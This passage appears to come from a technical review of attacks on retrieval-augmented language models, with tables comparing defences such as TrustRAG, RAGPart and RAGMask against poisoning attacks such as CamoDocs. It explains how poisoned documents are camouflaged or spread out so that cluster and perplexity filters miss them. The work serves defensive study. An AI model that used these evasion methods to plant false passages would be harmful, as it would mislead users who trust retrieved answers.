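| Copied-question detector | 75% | 40% | 28% | 8% | 7% | 12% |
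| Separate answers and a vote | 59% | 22% | 20% | 55% | 51% | 49% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 25% | 20% | 53% | 41% | 46% |
| Isolation forest | 76% | 42% | 25% | 62% | 65% | 59% |
| Language-model filter | 71% | 36% | 29% | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Reranker | 62% | 47% | 35% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| TrustRAG | 29% | 9% | 16% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 61% | 32% | 25% | 44% | 42% | 43% |

CamoDocs had strong average success mainly on HotpotQA, although the paper describes its average success as strong without that limit. On the other two collections, PoisonedRAG had a higher average than CamoDocs. A version of CamoDocs that also copied the question did much better there than the one that didn't, averaging 43% and 47%. Camouflage therefore makes the attack less successful, at least where the collection already contains good answers to the question. The tests on newer commercial models used only HotpotQA,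 where CamoDocs averaged 62% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

With no attack, the copied-question detector slightly lowered the share of correct answers, from 49.3% to 49.0% on HotpotQA, from 56.1% to 55.6% on Natural Questions and from 47.7% to 45.1% on MS MARCO. It can't run before indexing in this form because it needs the user's question.

The isolation forest is the closest of the seven to an embedding screen, but it compares the five retrieved passages only with each other and always discards the two most unusual. If most of the five are poisoned, a clean passage may be the outlier. Even when there is no attack, it discards 40% of what the retriever found. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about how a screen that compares each document with a large clean collection would perform.

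CamoDocs documents read unnaturally. Their average perplexity on HotpotQA was about 401 with GPT-2, and one sample mentions a musician's role on the "Snapchat County scene". None of the seven defences was a perplexity filter, and a reasonable one would probably catch many of these documents. SilentRetrieval, by contrast, produces fluent text, but Mahalanobis detection caught nearly a third of its documents.

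### What TrustRAG removes

TrustRAG did best against CamoDocs. It removes tight clusters from the retrieved passages, then removes passages that conflict with what the model already knows. Spreading out the CamoDocs documents raised their success rate against TrustRAG from 11.5% to 28.7% on HotpotQA, which confirms that much of TrustRAG's protection came from removing tight clusters.

Jung and colleagues measured the drawback with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model can answer only from the documents. The table shows results with no attack.

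| Collection | Correct without documents | Correct with ordinary retrieval | Correct with TrustRAG | Passages TrustRAG removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 12.8% |
| NeoQA | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 91.5% |

On HotpotQA, the model could answer many of the questions without documents, which hid much of the damage. On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the passages, and the assistant did hardly better than one with no documents. The collection has only 1,440 articles about 12 invented series of events, so unpoisoned articles on the same event resemble each other, as GuardRAG's unpoisoned paraphrases did. Changing the clustering threshold didn't solve the problem. Even the most permissive setting removed 64% of the passages, and the assistant answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly, while CamoDocs succeeded on 25%.

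A company's internal documents are more like NeoQA than HotpotQA, because a model has no prior knowledge of facts such as the company's hotel limit. A defence that looks harmless on questions about famous people may do significant harm on questions about internal documents.

### Changing how the store embeds or scores passages

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, try to make poisoned documents harder to retrieve without deciding which documents to reject.

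RAGPart splits a document into N fragments, embeds each one and averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments. It searches each set of averages separately and returns the documents that appear most often. This works because a fragment's embedding usually resembles the whole document's, so a clean document ranks about the same in every search.

Five fragments can form ten groups of three. If two of the fragments are hostile, one group contains neither of them, six contain one and three contain both. If a single hostile fragment is too diluted to get the document retrieved, only three of the ten searches are affected, and the document loses the vote. If the system instead joined the text of each group before embedding it, hostile text could influence nine of the ten searches.

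The dilution is an assumption of the analysis, though the experiments support it. RAGPart also needs ten vectors per document in this example instead of one. With 768 four-byte numbers per vector, a million documents would take about 31 gigabytes instead of 3.

After retrieval, RAGMask hides one short segment of a candidate passage at a time and measures how far the passage's similarity to the question falls. If the fall exceeds a set limit, it deletes the segment. It then ranks the shortened passages again. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and hiding a segment lowers a passage's similarity from 0.80 to 0.55, RAGMask would delete that segment, and the passage would probably drop out of the results.

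With 20 candidate passages of 250 tokens each, split into ten-token segments, the encoder has to run 500 times per question. This takes about half a second at 1,000 passages a second. RAGMask could also delete the sentence that contains the answer, because an honest passage may depend on that one sentence for its relevance.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on Natural Questions and FiQA with four encoders and four kinds of attack, including copied questions and a readable-prose attack they designed. Both methods consistently lowered the share of questions that retrieved a poisoned document, and RAGPart lowered it slightly more. Both also lowered the share that retrieved at least one relevant document, though RAGMask lowered it less. A perplexity filter could not have caught the readable attacks, because their text had lower perplexity (53 to 119) than the clean documents (143).

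The clean figure also shows that perplexity thresholds transfer poorly between studies. Qian measured an average perplexity of 28.4 for clean Natural Questions passages, also with GPT-2. A threshold of 50 would flag few clean documents in Qian's study but could flag most of them in the other.

The test documents suited both methods. Pathmanathan and colleagues took documents unrelated to a question and added text that made the store retrieve them. Once the methods dilute or delete that text, an irrelevant document remains. A passage that states the wrong hotel limit has no such addition. All of its fragments concern hotel prices, so it would rank well in all ten of RAGPart's searches, and deleting the relevant words would damage accurate passages on the subject just as much.

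They acknowledge this with the example of a document claiming that the capital of France is Berlin. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can identify it, because retrievers encode similarity of meaning and a document is recognisable as poison only after a model has generated an answer. That is slightly too strong, because a program could compare the document with passages that name Paris and find the contradiction before any model answers a question. The program would still need a reason to trust one source over the other, such as a record of who wrote each passage.
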